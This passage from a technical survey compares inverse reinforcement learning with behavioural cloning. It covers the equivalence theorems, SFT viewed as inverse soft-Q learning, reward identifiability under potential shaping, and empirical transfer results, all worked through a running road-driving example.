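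The last term adds up V(sₜ₊₁) − E[V(sₜ₊₁)], which is how much better each state the expert reached was than the average outcome of the action taken. It also includes how much better the starting state was than the average starting state.

In the road example, every drive starts at the junction and each action has only one possible outcome. With β = 1 and rewards of ln 4 for the coast road and 0 for the motorway, J* = ln(4 + 1) = ln 5.

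| Drive | Share of drives | IRL loss | Maximum-likelihood loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coast road | 0.8 | ln 5 − ln 4 = 0.223 | −ln 0.8 = 0.223 |
| Motorway | 0.2 | ln 5 − 0 = 1.609 | −ln 0.2 = 1.609 |

The average is ln 5 − 0.8 ln 4 = 0.500 in both columns, which is the total cloning loss of 50.0 divided by the 100 drives. The two losses also agree for rewards that fit less well, such as a coast reward of 1, where both are 0.513.

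The first of the theorem's two parts compares IRL over any class of rewards with maximum likelihood over the soft-optimal policies that the class can produce. With unlimited data, the effects of chance in the starting state and transitions average out to zero, so the two losses are the same up to the factor β. With a finite number of demonstrations, this also holds if the starting state and all transitions are deterministic. Rewards that differ only by potential shaping, which moves reward between time steps, produce the same policy and count as one candidate.

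The second part starts from any class of policies whose log-probabilities are bounded, and gives each policy π the reward β log π(a | s). Cloning over the policies is then equivalent to IRL over these log-policy rewards, for any amount of data and even with random transitions. This is because every state has a soft value of zero. The value after the last step is zero, so the soft value of a state at the last step is β log Σ exp(log π(a | s)) = β log 1 = 0. The same calculation then applies to each earlier step. Since all states have the same value, no random transition is luckier than another. In the road example the rewards are −0.223 for a left turn, −1.609 for a right turn and 0 for driving on. J* is then ln(0.8 + 0.2) = 0, and the IRL loss is 0.8 × 0.223 + 0.2 × 1.609 = 0.500 again.

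Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour call these rewards myopic because an agent can maximise them without looking ahead. This supports the view that there is one problem but weakens its implications, since cloning counts as IRL over a class of rewards that already contain the finished policies. The objection that the families return different things still holds, because the theorem compares solutions within one environment and doesn't show how useful a log-policy reward would be after a landslide changed that environment.

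In practice, the choice between IRL and cloning depends on whether a small class of rewards or a small class of policies contains the expert. Ignoring computation, IRL is better when a few reward weights account for a complicated policy. Cloning is better when a simple formula gives the expert's action probabilities but no reward in the chosen class produces them. When the chosen class contains the expert and transitions are deterministic, the error bounds for both methods are proportional to d/n, where d is the number of adjustable weights and n is the number of demonstrations.

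### Supervised fine-tuning as inverse Q-learning

Language models fit the deterministic case well. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the next state is always the old text with that token added. In *Beyond Imitation*, Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) prove that supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is a special case of inverse soft-Q learning (IQ-Learn), an IRL method that Garg and colleagues introduced in 2021.

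IQ-Learn searches over Q-functions instead of rewards. Each Q-function determines a soft-optimal policy, with log π(a | s) = Q(s, a) − V(s) at temperature 1, and also a reward, Q(s, a) − V(s′) when the next state is certain and there is no discounting. The learner can therefore adjust one function instead of alternating between a reward and a policy. Without a penalty on the reward, it maximises

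E_expert[ Σₜ (Q(sₜ, aₜ) − V(sₜ₊₁)) ] − E[V(s₀)],

the expert's total reward minus the highest soft value available at the start. Adding and subtracting V(sₜ) inside the sum splits it in two. One part is Σ (Q(sₜ, aₜ) − V(sₜ)), which is the total log-probability of the expert's tokens. In the other, Σ (V(sₜ) − V(sₜ₊₁)), all the values cancel except the first and the last. The last is zero because the text has ended, and the first cancels with −V(s₀). Only the log-probability remains, and maximising it is SFT.

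Each condition matters. If the next state were random, V(s′) would differ from its average, and the luck term would return. A discount factor below 1 would give later tokens less weight than earlier ones, but SFT weights all tokens equally. A penalty on the reward would add a term that SFT doesn't have.

Li and colleagues conclude that SFT learns a reward for every token as well as a policy, and they report gains from training on rewards derived this way. Their proof reinterprets what SFT already learns by treating logits, the numbers a language model converts into token probabilities, as Q-values. Adding 5 to every logit in one state changes the rewards calculated from them but leaves the probabilities and the SFT loss unchanged. Li and colleagues also prove that the error in the reward is at most the error in the policy divided by μ, a measure of how sharply the penalty on rewards curves.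 This bound doesn't cover ordinary SFT, because their equivalence with SFT assumes no such penalty.

Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) derive a similar result differently in *Implicit Reward as the Bridge*. They start from occupancy matching but replace the entropy term, which would encourage random tokens and damage the model's language, with a penalty for moving away from the original model. With total variation as the divergence, the objective reduces to the log-probability of the expert's answers plus constants. The reward is β log(π/π_ref) plus a difference of values, where π_ref is the original model. This reward has the same form as the implicit reward in direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers.

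The term containing π_ref is one of the constants, so the penalty meant to keep the model close to its starting point doesn't affect SFT's gradient. The derivation also replaces the conjugate of total variation with the identity function, which is correct only for rewards between −½ and ½. The proof by Li and colleagues doesn't need this step and is the firmer of the two.

### Where the identity breaks down

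Random transitions make the two losses differ when data are limited. Suppose a swing bridge on the way to the coast is closed to cars half the time, and a driver who turns left and finds it closed has to take the motorway. Let the coast road be worth c and the motorway 0, so that a left turn is worth c/2 on average. A soft-optimal driver then turns left with probability e^(c/2)/(e^(c/2) + 1). Suppose the driver turns left on 80 of 100 drives and gets across on 45 of those 80, when the expected number is 40.

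Maximum likelihood uses only the turns and sets c/2 = ln 4, which gives c = 2.77. IRL matches the share of drives that reached the coast, 0.45. A learner can average that only by turning left 90 per cent of the time, so IRL sets c/2 = ln 9, which gives c = 4.39. The driver's luck with the bridge is thus treated as a stronger preference. If the driver had got across on 50 or more of the drives, no finite reward would have fitted, because even a learner that always turns left averages only 0.5. With more drives, the effect of luck shrinks and both estimates approach the same value.

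If the class of rewards is restricted, IRL and ordinary cloning can give different results even with unlimited data. Suppose the city has two junctions of the same kind, and the driver turns towards the coast 80 per cent of the time at one and 40 per cent at the other, where the sign is confusing. With a single reward weight for coast roads, IRL must give the same probability at both junctions, which is 60 per cent if traffic is equal. A clone with a separate entry for each junction gives 80 and 40. The first part of the theorem still holds, since maximum likelihood over the same one-weight policies also gives 60 per cent. The driver isn't soft-optimal for any reward in the class, but is soft-optimal for a log-policy reward, which can differ between the junctions.

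A deterministic expert causes a different problem. If the driver had turned left every time, a clone could do the same. Soft-optimal policies give every action some probability, so IRL would keep raising the preference for the coast road, and the loss would approach zero without reaching it. The theorem excludes this case by requiring bounded log-probabilities, although cloning has its best guarantees for deterministic experts.

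Even where the two losses have nearly the same minimum, the maximum-likelihood loss can be much harder to minimise. The IRL loss is convex in the reward, so a downhill search can't get stuck in a poor local minimum. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that the maximum-likelihood loss, as a function of the reward, isn't always convex when transitions are random. In their example, the agent first chooses between an action that always leads to state Y and a gamble that leads to X or Y with equal probability. The agent can then collect or decline a reward, which is worth x in X and y in Y. In the only demonstration, the agent gambles, reaches Y and collects the reward.

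| Reward (x, y) | Maximum-likelihood loss | IRL loss | Luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 4) | 1.292 | 0.346 | 0.946 |
| (−4, 2) | 1.480 | 0.426 | 1.054 |
| Midpoint (−1, 3) | 1.643 | 0.275 | 1.368 |

The maximum-likelihood loss is not convex, because it is higher at the midpoint than at both ends. The IRL loss is lower at the midpoint, and the luck term accounts for all of the difference between the two losses.

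When transitions are random, the learner therefore faces a trade-off between computation and accuracy. The IRL loss is easier to minimise, but it treats lucky outcomes as evidence of the expert's preferences, which can increase the learner's error. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour expect maximum likelihood over soft-optimal policies to use the data more efficiently, but nobody knows whether an algorithm can always find the maximum-likelihood policy in reasonable time. It is an open question whether any IRL algorithm can be both statistically optimal and computationally practical in this setting, even when the states are few enough to list in a table.

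## How much of the reward can demonstrations reveal?

An IRL algorithm that found the exact minimum of its loss, with unlimited demonstrations, would still not know the driver's reward. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, point out that several rewards often fit the data equally well even in the limit of infinite data. The reason is that a choice depends on the reward for an action plus the value of whatever follows it, and the demonstrations show only the effect of the sum. If the driver in the road example is soft-optimal at temperature 1, turning left on 80 per cent of drives gives one equation,

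(r_left + c) − (r_right + m) = ln 4,

where r_left and r_right are the rewards for the two turns, and c and m are the rewards for driving the coast road and the motorway. One equation can't determine four numbers. More drives would make the 80 per cent more precise, but they wouldn't add a second equation.

### Potential shaping

One reward that satisfies this equation, the turn reward, gives ln 4 for turning left and 0 for everything else. Another, the road reward, gives ln 4 for driving the coast road and 0 for everything else. Under both, a drive along the coast earns ln 4 in total and a drive along the motorway earns 0, so both predict a left turn with probability 0.8.

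Potential shaping turns one into the other. It moves reward between time steps by adding the change in a function of the state. One picks a potential Φ, which assigns a number to each state, and replaces r(s, a) with

r(s, a) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where s′ is the next state. Over a whole trajectory the potentials cancel in pairs, and only −Φ at the start and the discounted Φ at the end remain. If Φ is zero at the end, all trajectories from the same start gain or lose the same amount, so shaping doesn't change which of them is better or by how much.

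The potential that turns the turn reward into the road reward is −ln 4 on the coast road and 0 in the other three states:

- Turning left now earns ln 4 + Φ(coast road) − Φ(junction) = ln 4 − ln 4 = 0.
- Driving the coast road now earns 0 + Φ(end) − Φ(coast road) = ln 4.
- Turning right and driving the motorway still earn 0.

Now suppose roadworks swap the two roads, so that a left turn leads to the motorway and a right turn leads to the coast. The turn reward still gives ln 4 for turning left, so it predicts that the driver will turn left, onto the motorway, with probability 0.8. The road reward now makes a right turn worth ln 4, so it predicts a right turn with probability 0.8. The 100 demonstrations support both predictions equally.

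This is consistent with Ng, Harada and Russell's 1999 proof that shaping leaves the optimal policies unchanged in every MDP, whatever its transitions. The shaping term depends on the next state, so it has to change when the map does. If the term were recalculated after the swap, turning left would keep its ln 4, turning right would lose ln 4, and the coast road would add that ln 4 back, so the prediction would still be a left turn. The road reward is the shaped reward with the old next states built in. A learner that stores one number for each state and action can't separate the part that comes from the driver's tastes from the part that comes from the old map.

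### The log-policy reward on a new map

The log-policy reward, which is −0.22 for turning left and −1.61 for turning right, satisfies the same equation. Its soft value was zero in every state of the driver's environment, and it stays zero when the environment changes. The earlier calculation relies only on the probabilities in each state adding up to 1, so it holds for any transition probabilities and any policy π that gives every action a positive probability. Because the value of what follows an action is always zero, Q_soft(s, a) is just log π(a | s). With γ below 1, the same values are still a solution of the soft Bellman equations, and the only one. The soft-optimal policy for this reward is therefore π whatever the transitions are. The log-policy reward predicts a left turn with probability 0.8 after the swap, after the landslide and on any other map with the same junction, exactly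 as the clone does.

A planner that leaves out the bonus for randomness can behave differently from the clone, but for a bad reason. At a junction where the expert chose each turn half the time, both turns carry a penalty of 0.69. On a new map, such a planner might take a longer route to avoid that junction, even if the expert liked both roads.

### The feasible set

The feasible set contains all reward functions consistent with the observed behaviour under a stated model of the expert. For an optimal expert, *Reward Compatibility* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2025) defines it as all rewards under which no policy has a higher expected total than the expert's. The set always contains the all-zero reward that troubled Ng and Russell. If the driver always turned left, it would contain every reward for which r_left + c is at least r_right + m. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal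 Demonstrator* (2026) removes the arbitrary scale by requiring rewards to be non-negative and add up to 1, which makes the set a polytope, a bounded region with flat sides. If only the two roads have rewards, c can then be anywhere from 0.5 to 1.

For a soft-optimal expert there is an exact formula. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, take a policy π with positive probabilities and let v be any function that assigns a number to each state. They prove that exactly one reward has π as its soft-optimal policy and v as its soft value function:

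r(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ E[v(s′)],

where λ is the temperature. This is the log-policy reward plus shaping with the potential −v. The policy fixes the first term, and v is completely free. With n states and k actions there are nk rewards to find. The policy supplies only n(k − 1) independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state add up to 1, and this leaves n unknowns, one for each state.

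The road example has four rewards and one independent probability, which leaves three free values, for the junction, the coast road and the motorway. Here are five members of its feasible set:

| Reward | Left turn | Right turn | Coast road | Motorway | Value of junction | Probability of left after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-policy | −0.22 | −1.61 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Turn | 1.39 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.61 | 0.8 |
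| Half turn, half road | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 | 0 | 1.61 | 0.5 |
| Road | 0 | 0 | 1.39 | 0 | 1.61 | 0.2 |
| Dislike of the motorway | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.39 | 0.22 | 0.2 |

A driver who sometimes takes the worse of two roads reveals more about the reward than one who never does, because how often they take it shows how much worse it is. This holds only if the model of the driver's mistakes is right. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) shows that the feasible set, meaning the rewards consistent with the expert's behaviour, has one dimension per state for a soft-optimal expert but one per state-action pair for an optimal expert.

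Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour extend the result to continuous states and actions. They also note that rewards can take any value on state-action pairs the expert never reaches. The penalty for sitting at the barrier after a landslide is one such reward.

This ambiguity doesn't affect comparisons between policies on the old map. Shaping adds the same amount to the value of every policy from a given state, so differences between policies stay the same. For example, always turning left beats always turning right by 1.39 under all five rewards in the table. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) proves this in general for fixed transitions and a fixed discount factor, and concludes that a clone is enough for such comparisons. The ambiguity matters when someone changes the map or the discount factor, or wants to interpret the reward itself. Skalse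 and colleagues therefore propose comparing the changes to a reward that would leave the data the same with the changes that wouldn't interfere with its intended use.

### A second environment or discount factor

Watching the driver on the new map would answer most of the question. Let t = r_left − r_right be the driver's taste for turning left, and d = c − m the taste for the coast road. The original demonstrations give t + d = ln 4. After the swap, a left turn leads to the motorway, so the log odds of turning left are t − d. If the driver now turns right on 80 per cent of drives, t − d = −ln 4, so t = 0 and d = ln 4. If the driver still turns left on 80 per cent of drives, t = ln 4 and d = 0.

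A second driver with the same tastes but less patience would also help. The road comes one step after the turn, so a discount factor of ½ makes the log-odds t + d/2. If this driver turns left on two drives out of three, the log-odds are ln 2, half of ln 4, so again t = 0 and d = ln 4.

Cao and colleagues prove a general version. Each environment has its own unknown value function, but the same reward has to satisfy the formula in both. With n states and k actions, this gives nk equations for 2n unknown values. If the two environments differ enough in their transitions or discount factors, the two policies determine the reward up to an added constant. They differ enough if two value functions, one in each environment, can have equal shaping terms for every state and action only when at least one of the functions is constant.

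In the road example, one can still add one constant to the rewards for both turns and another to the rewards for both roads without affecting any choice, because every drive includes one turn and one road. The rewards of a driver who likes the coast and a driver who dislikes the motorway differ only by such a constant. To tell the two drivers apart, one would have to offer them another option, such as staying at home.

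The theorem assumes that the learner knows both policies exactly. When the policies are estimated, small differences between environments are of little use, and Cao and colleagues warn that the equations need to be well conditioned, meaning that small errors in the policies don't cause large errors in the reward. Suppose the true value of d is ln 4 and the learner sees 100 drives in each setting. The standard error of d is about 0.18 if the second setting is the swap, and 0.66 if the second setting instead has a discount factor of ½. With a second discount factor of 0.99, the standard error is about 35, which is too large for the estimate to be useful.

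The result also assumes that the reward is the same in both settings and that the temperature is known. An optimal expert never reveals the scale of the reward, because doubling every reward leaves the best policy unchanged. Cao and colleagues cite Amin and Singh, who showed that such an expert's demonstrations in suitably chosen environments identify a reward on states up to its scale and an added constant.

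Without a second environment, we need an assumption to replace the missing equation. The adversarial method of Fu and colleagues assumes that the reward depends only on the state, which sets t to zero and attributes the whole preference to the road. That seems sensible for a driver who likes the sea, but it would be wrong for a driver in Britain who turns left to avoid crossing oncoming traffic.

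### Choosing a reward, or avoiding the choice

One way to add the missing information is normalisation. The user chooses reference probabilities μ(a | s) for the actions in each state and a number g(s), and requires that

Σₐ μ(a | s) r(s, a) = g(s).

Exactly one reward in the feasible set of a soft-optimal expert meets this condition. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* finds it with a method called GenPQR (Generalized Policy-to-Q-to-Reward), which has three steps:

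1. Clone the expert's policy with any classifier, and take the logarithm of its probabilities, u(s, a).
2. Use regression to estimate the Q-function that the policy μ has under the reward u − g.
3. Set r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Σ μ(a′ | s) Q(s, a′) + g(s), where the sum runs over the actions a′.

Economists often give a reference action, such as doing nothing, a reward of zero. In the road example, let the reference action be turning right at the junction and driving on elsewhere. The Q-values at the junction are −0.22 for left and −1.61 for right, so the reward for turning left is 1.39 and all the others are 0. GenPQR has returned the turn reward. If the driver actually likes the coast, it will predict the wrong turn after the swap. The normalisation sets both roads' rewards to zero whatever the data, because driving on is the only action on either road.

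A better normalisation uses evidence from outside the demonstrations. In medicine, g could come from historical outcomes under standard care, and here it could come from drivers' ratings of the two roads. In *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025) instead use a least-squares rule to pick one reward after cloning. They describe the result as a representative of the feasible set, since the rule doesn't remove the ambiguity.

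Another option is to plan for the whole feasible set. Lazzati and Metelli divide methods that do this on a new map into three groups. Best-case methods pick any feasible reward and act as if it were the true one. Worst-case methods pick the policy that loses least under the least favourable feasible reward. This policy can be overcautious and hard to compute. Average-case methods minimise the expected loss, which they can do by planning with the average reward.

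The average depends on how one weights the rewards. The usual choice treats all rewards between −1 and 1 as equally likely, but Lazzati and Metelli show that this can make some policies more likely than others before any demonstrations are seen. They instead limit the value of each state and the advantage of each action, which removes that bias. For a soft-optimal expert who can reach every state, the average reward is then the log-policy reward, up to scale and an added constant. This follows from the formula of Cao and colleagues, because for every value function v within the limits, −v is also within them, so the shaping terms cancel in the average and leave only log π.

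Averaging over all the rewards the demonstrations allow therefore leads back to the clone's reward. Lazzati and Metelli tested their averages on a 10 by 10 grid where, on the new map, each arrow action moved the agent in the opposite direction. The resulting policies mostly tried to repeat the expert's actions in the states the expert had visited, although those actions now had the opposite effect. Lazzati and Metelli defend the log-policy reward as the choice with the smallest average error when nothing else is known. In the road example, their weighting treats a liking for the coast and a dislike of it as equally plausible, so d is zero on average and the whole preference is attributed to the turn. But we usually know more than that, and most people would guess that the driver cares more about the road.

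Computing the entire feasible set is impractical when there are many states. Lazzati and colleagues give an example in which the reward is θ for action a₁ and 0 for action a₂ in every state. If an optimal expert always takes a₁, θ can be anything from 0 to 1. If the expert takes a₂ in just one state, only θ = 0 makes all the expert's choices optimal. A learner that hasn't checked every state can't tell these cases apart. With a million states, it needs at least a million samples, even though the reward has only one parameter.

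They therefore score each reward instead of only asking whether it is feasible. The score is the best possible expected total under that reward minus the expert's expected total. Suppose an expert who can choose between a muffin, a cake and a soup eats the muffin. A reward that gives the muffin 0.99, the cake 1 and the soup 0 scores 0.01. One that gives the muffin 0 instead scores 1. Neither reward is feasible, but the first is much closer to explaining the choice. Their algorithm explores the environment once without a reward. It can then estimate the score of any proposed reward and accept it if the score is below a threshold. When the transitions and rewards are linear in known features, the number of samples it needs depends on the number of features, not the number of states.

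We can use the score to reject a bad reward, but not to choose between good ones. In the road example, the best total under the turn reward is 1.39 and the driver averages 0.8 × 1.39 = 1.11, so the score is 0.28. The road reward has the same score. Halving any reward halves its score, and the all-zero reward gets a perfect 0, so we can compare scores only between rewards on the same scale.

### When the expert's way of planning is unknown

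So far we have assumed that the learner knows how the expert turns a reward into choices, even if it doesn't know the reward. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop this assumption. They describe a person as a pair (p, R), where R is a reward and the planner p maps any reward to a policy. The planner contains all of the person's rationality and biases. A pair is compatible with a policy π if p(R) = π.

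Every reward is then compatible with every policy, because for any reward R and policy π, p could be the planner that returns π whatever the reward. Even perfect knowledge of someone's behaviour therefore rules out no reward. Armstrong and Mindermann combine this with an earlier result to show that, for any policy the learner might follow, some reward makes the policy's loss at least half of the largest loss possible. If each road's reward can be anything from −1 to 1, a learner that always takes the coast road loses 2 when the coast road is worth −1 and the motorway 1. Tossing a coin at the junction loses at most 1, and no policy has a smaller maximum loss.

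Observing the driver in more environments doesn't solve this problem. A driver who hates the coast and plans backwards, so that worse options are more probable, would make the same turns on both maps as a soft-optimal driver who likes the coast, including the right turn after the swap. The calculation that gave d = ln 4 assumed a soft-optimal driver. For the backwards planner, the same data give d = −ln 4.

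A natural response is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs the pair. They point to three compatible pairs that are nearly as short as any can be:

- A planner that always returns π, with a reward of zero. This driver turns left out of habit and wants nothing.
- A planner that maximises the immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever π does and 0 for anything else.
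- A planner that minimises the immediate reward, with the negative of that reward.

Running the planner of any compatible pair on its reward produces π, and a few more instructions turn π into any one of these three pairs. In any reasonable programming language, each of the three is therefore at most slightly longer than the shortest compatible pair. Reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward also takes very little code, so the driver who likes the coast and plans well is almost exactly as simple as the driver who hates it and plans backwards.

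The argument also depends on Armstrong and Mindermann's conjecture that the true pair is considerably more complex than these three. Their evidence is that human biases are intricate and that people disagree about what is rational. In one experiment, thinking about the last digits of their social security number changed how much people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A correct planner would have to reproduce such details.

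This evidence is weaker than the proofs. It suggests that the true pair is complex, but the three degenerate pairs are complex too, since each contains the person's whole policy. The shortest program for that policy might work by combining goals with a way of pursuing them. If so, the true pair would be among the simplest. The sign of the reward would still be hard to determine, because the reversed pair would be almost as simple.

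One could argue similarly about physics by pairing empty initial conditions with a law that lists every event in history. A follow-up post, *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, points out that when two physical theories make identical predictions, it makes no practical difference which one people use. Preferences are different, because a learner that acts on the driver's behalf has to decide whether to take the coast road.

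Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the learner needs "normative assumptions" that it can't get from observation alone. These are beliefs about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational. They note that people often agree about what others want and when others are being irrational, so people must already share some of these assumptions. Soft-optimality is one such assumption, and it rules out the backwards planner.

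A practical alternative is to observe people on tasks where the reward is known. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) describes two ways to use such data. The learner can fit a model of how people plan, or learn a direct mapping from behaviour to reward. In the road example, one could pay the driver to reach the coast, then count the driver's wrong turns. This still assumes the driver plans the same way when following their own preferences.

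The assumed planner will never be an exact model of the person, so it matters how much its errors affect the inferred reward. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) proves that an arbitrarily small error in the model can cause a large error in the reward. But in its experiments across several biases and environments, and in its analysis of real human behaviour, the error in the reward fell consistently as the model became more accurate. The study left out the ambiguity that comes from potential shaping, which would remain even with a perfect model of the person.

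## Is it worth estimating a reward?

A learner that estimates a reward has to choose one of the many that fit the demonstrations and then plan with it. Either step can go wrong, and behavioural cloning skips both. Piot and colleagues asked in 2013 whether estimating a reward is worthwhile. Their theory suggested that it isn't, but their experiments suggested that it depends on the kind of reward the expert is pursuing.

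### The 2013 comparison

The theory starts with a classifier that disagrees with the expert with probability ε in the states the expert visits. If every reward lies between −R_max and R_max, the classifier's policy falls short of the expert by at most

2R_max ε/(1 − γ)².

One wrong action can lower the total discounted reward by at most 2R_max/(1 − γ), the gap between the best and worst possible totals. The expert takes a discounted total of 1/(1 − γ) steps, so multiplying these two quantities by the clone's error rate bounds how far its total reward can fall below the expert's. This extends the argument about compounding errors to tasks that never end. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between −1 and 1, an error rate of 1 per cent gives a bound of 200, which is already the largest possible gap, so the guarantee is useful only for very accurate clones.

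*Inverse Reinforcement Learning through Structured Classification* (Klein, Geist and colleagues, 2012) presents the rival method, SCIRL, which is designed to find a reward without planning. For each state and action, SCIRL estimates ω(s, a), the feature totals the expert would collect by taking action a in state s and then continuing as usual. If the reward is θ·φ(s, a), the expert's Q-value is θ·ω(s, a). SCIRL therefore trains a classifier that picks the action with the highest θ·ω(s, a), and uses the classifier's weights θ as the reward weights. In the road example, with one feature for the coast road, ω is 1 for a left turn and 0 for a right turn. The classifier must have a positive θ to pick left, so the reward for driving along the coast is positive.

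SCIRL's bound is

C/(1 − γ) · (2R_max ε/(1 − γ) + ε_Q),

where R_max now refers to the recovered reward. The factor C is at least 1 and grows if the best policy for that reward visits states that the expert rarely does, while ε_Q measures the error in ω. With C = 1 and ε_Q = 0 the formula is the same as the classifier's, so Piot and colleagues concluded that, in theory, estimating a reward only adds errors.

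The two bounds measure different things, though. The classifier's bound limits the loss under any reward, including the expert's true one, while SCIRL's limits how far the expert falls short of the best policy under the recovered reward. Even an all-zero reward would make that shortfall zero. Both bounds are also upper limits, and the actual values may be far lower in practice.

Piot and colleagues generated 100 random MDPs with 50 to 100 states, five to ten actions and two to five possible next states for each action. The expert followed the optimal policy, and each demonstration was a single run of 50 to 500 steps. They compared a classifier with SCIRL and relative entropy IRL. They then made 50 altered versions of each MDP, changing the probabilities of the next states but not which next states were possible.

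| Expert's reward | Original probabilities | Altered probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| A random number for every state-action pair | Classifier ahead as data increased | Classifier still the better choice |
| Non-zero for at most one pair in 50 | IRL better than before, classifier slightly worse | With enough data, IRL beat a perfect copy of the expert's old policy |
| A random number for every state, whatever the action | IRL ahead | IRL beat the perfect copy with less data |

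Piot and colleagues explain the pattern, without proof, by how far ahead the expert has to look. When every state-action pair has its own reward, the expert's choice depends largely on the immediate reward, and a learner that makes a mistake soon finds other rewards. When rewards are rare or attach only to states, an action matters mainly for where it leads, and a mistake can make the learner miss a reward many steps away.

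The comparison also gave IRL more information, since its planner knew all the transition probabilities and the classifier had only the demonstration. Each learner used a table, and the tests began in a random state. A 50-step run visits at most 50 states, so in the larger problems the classifier had no information about at least some of the states where a test could start. IRL could fill these gaps by planning. The experiments therefore measured the value of a reward together with a model of the environment. They included no apprenticeship method that used the model without trying to find the true reward.

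### Reusing a reward when the environment changes

Adversarial IRL provided an early test on harder control problems. Fu, Luo and Levine describe two tasks on their project page. In one, a point has to go round a wall to reach a goal, and the wall moves between training and testing. In the other, a four-legged robot learns to walk and then has to move with its two front legs shortened and disabled. The learner estimated a reward in the original environment and used it to train a new policy in the changed one.

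Fu and colleagues found that adversarial IRL and GAIL performed about equally well at ordinary imitation, but adversarial IRL did far better after the change. GAIL doesn't produce a reward that is useful for retraining. The tasks suited adversarial IRL, which assumes that the reward depends only on the state, as it does for reaching a goal or walking in a given direction. The driver in the road example who likes turning left would break that assumption.

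In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) dropped the assumption and gave every state and action its own reward weight. Each learner received 100 demonstrations from a soft-optimal expert in random MDPs with 20 states and five actions. Some learners saw the expert in only one environment, and others in up to ten with the same reward but different transition probabilities. Villin and colleagues then tested the learners in 1,000 new environments and recorded the worst loss compared with the expert. The table gives these losses multiplied by 100, for training environments that differed from each other by similar amounts and for ones that differed unevenly.

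| Method | Training environments | Similar differences | Uneven differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | One | 15.1 | 20.0 |
| IRL | One | 18.2 | 24.4 |
| GAIL | One | 26.6 | 96.1 |
| RIME, a single policy that imitates experts across environments | Several | 4.9 | 24.5 |
| IRL, each environment in turn | Ten | 3.2 | 19.6 |
| IRL, learner chooses the environment | Up to ten | 2.9 | 12.6 |

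A reward learned in one environment transferred slightly worse than a cloned policy. We would expect this from the example of the driver with swapped roads. A single environment leaves one value per state unknown, and a planner that relies on wrong guesses for those values can do more damage than a policy that does not adjust to the change.

Using several environments made the reward far more useful, but part of that gain came from imitation alone. When the environments differed to a similar degree, RIME cut the loss from 15.1 to 4.9 by imitating experts in more than one of them, and IRL reduced it further to 3.2. When they differed unevenly, IRL did no better than the clone if it went through the environments in turn, and only the learner that chose its environments did clearly better.

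That learner asks for its next demonstration wherever it would learn most about the parts of the reward that are still uncertain. In a test with 100 mazes, it did as well after 20 demonstrations as IRL did after 100 when IRL went through the mazes in turn. It often picked mazes whose goals were all walled off. A soft-optimal expert wanders at random in such a maze, which shows that the squares it can reach are all worth the same.

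Villin and colleagues also proved that, once the learner has tried every available environment, its loss across them shrinks in proportion to the number of demonstrations. A new environment can add a loss that more demonstrations never remove if the best policy there depends on something that no training environment revealed, such as how much the driver would mind being stuck at a landslide barrier.

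Even with a good reward, a learner needs a good estimate of the transition probabilities to find a good policy in a new environment. In *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026) separate the error of a transferred policy into a part that comes from the original demonstrations, through the reward, and a part that comes from the learner's estimate of the new transition probabilities. They recommend taking the new environment into account while estimating the reward, not afterwards.

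### Data and computing costs

Even if the environment stays the same, estimating a reward might be worthwhile because it could reduce the number of demonstrations needed. With deterministic transitions, cloning and IRL have the same error rate of d/n, where d is the number of adjustable weights and n is the number of demonstrations. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also proved that no method of estimating the reward weights can improve on this rate by more than logarithmic factors. So IRL needs fewer demonstrations than cloning only if the reward has fewer weights than the policy. A table of rewards for every state and action doesn't reduce the number of demonstrations, because it has as many entries to estimate as a table of action probabilities.

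Estimating a reward can take far fewer demonstrations than cloning when the reward is simple. On a grid with 16,384 states and four actions, a table clone has 49,152 free action probabilities to estimate, while a reward with one weight for each of 64 regions has 64 parameters. With deterministic moves and a soft-optimal expert, the d/n rates imply that the table clone would need about 770 times as many demonstrations. Osa and colleagues advise choosing between cloning and IRL according to whether the policy or the reward describes the behaviour more compactly. One of their examples is a four-legged robot that learns which footholds are stable and can then choose its steps on new terrain.

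Random transitions can reverse the advantage. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour replace d with an effective dimension, which for a single weight is the variance of the expert's feature total divided by the curvature of the IRL loss. In the swing-bridge example, a left turn reaches the coast only half the time. A driver who turns left with probability 0.8 reaches it on 40 per cent of drives, so the variance is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. The curvature is ¼ × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.04. The effective dimension is therefore 6 instead of 1, and IRL needs about six times as many drives as cloning to estimate the same number, because it has to average out the bridge's randomness.

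A learner can sometimes benefit from knowing that the reward is simple without settling on a single reward. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (2025) considers a case with infinitely many questions in which every answer is correct. Any policy earns the maximum reward there, even though trying to copy the demonstrator's exact choice of answers would be hopeless. The paper treats recovering the reward as harder than learning a good policy, and as impossible from demonstrations alone. Its methods for small classes of rewards keep track of several candidates, much as apprenticeship learning does.

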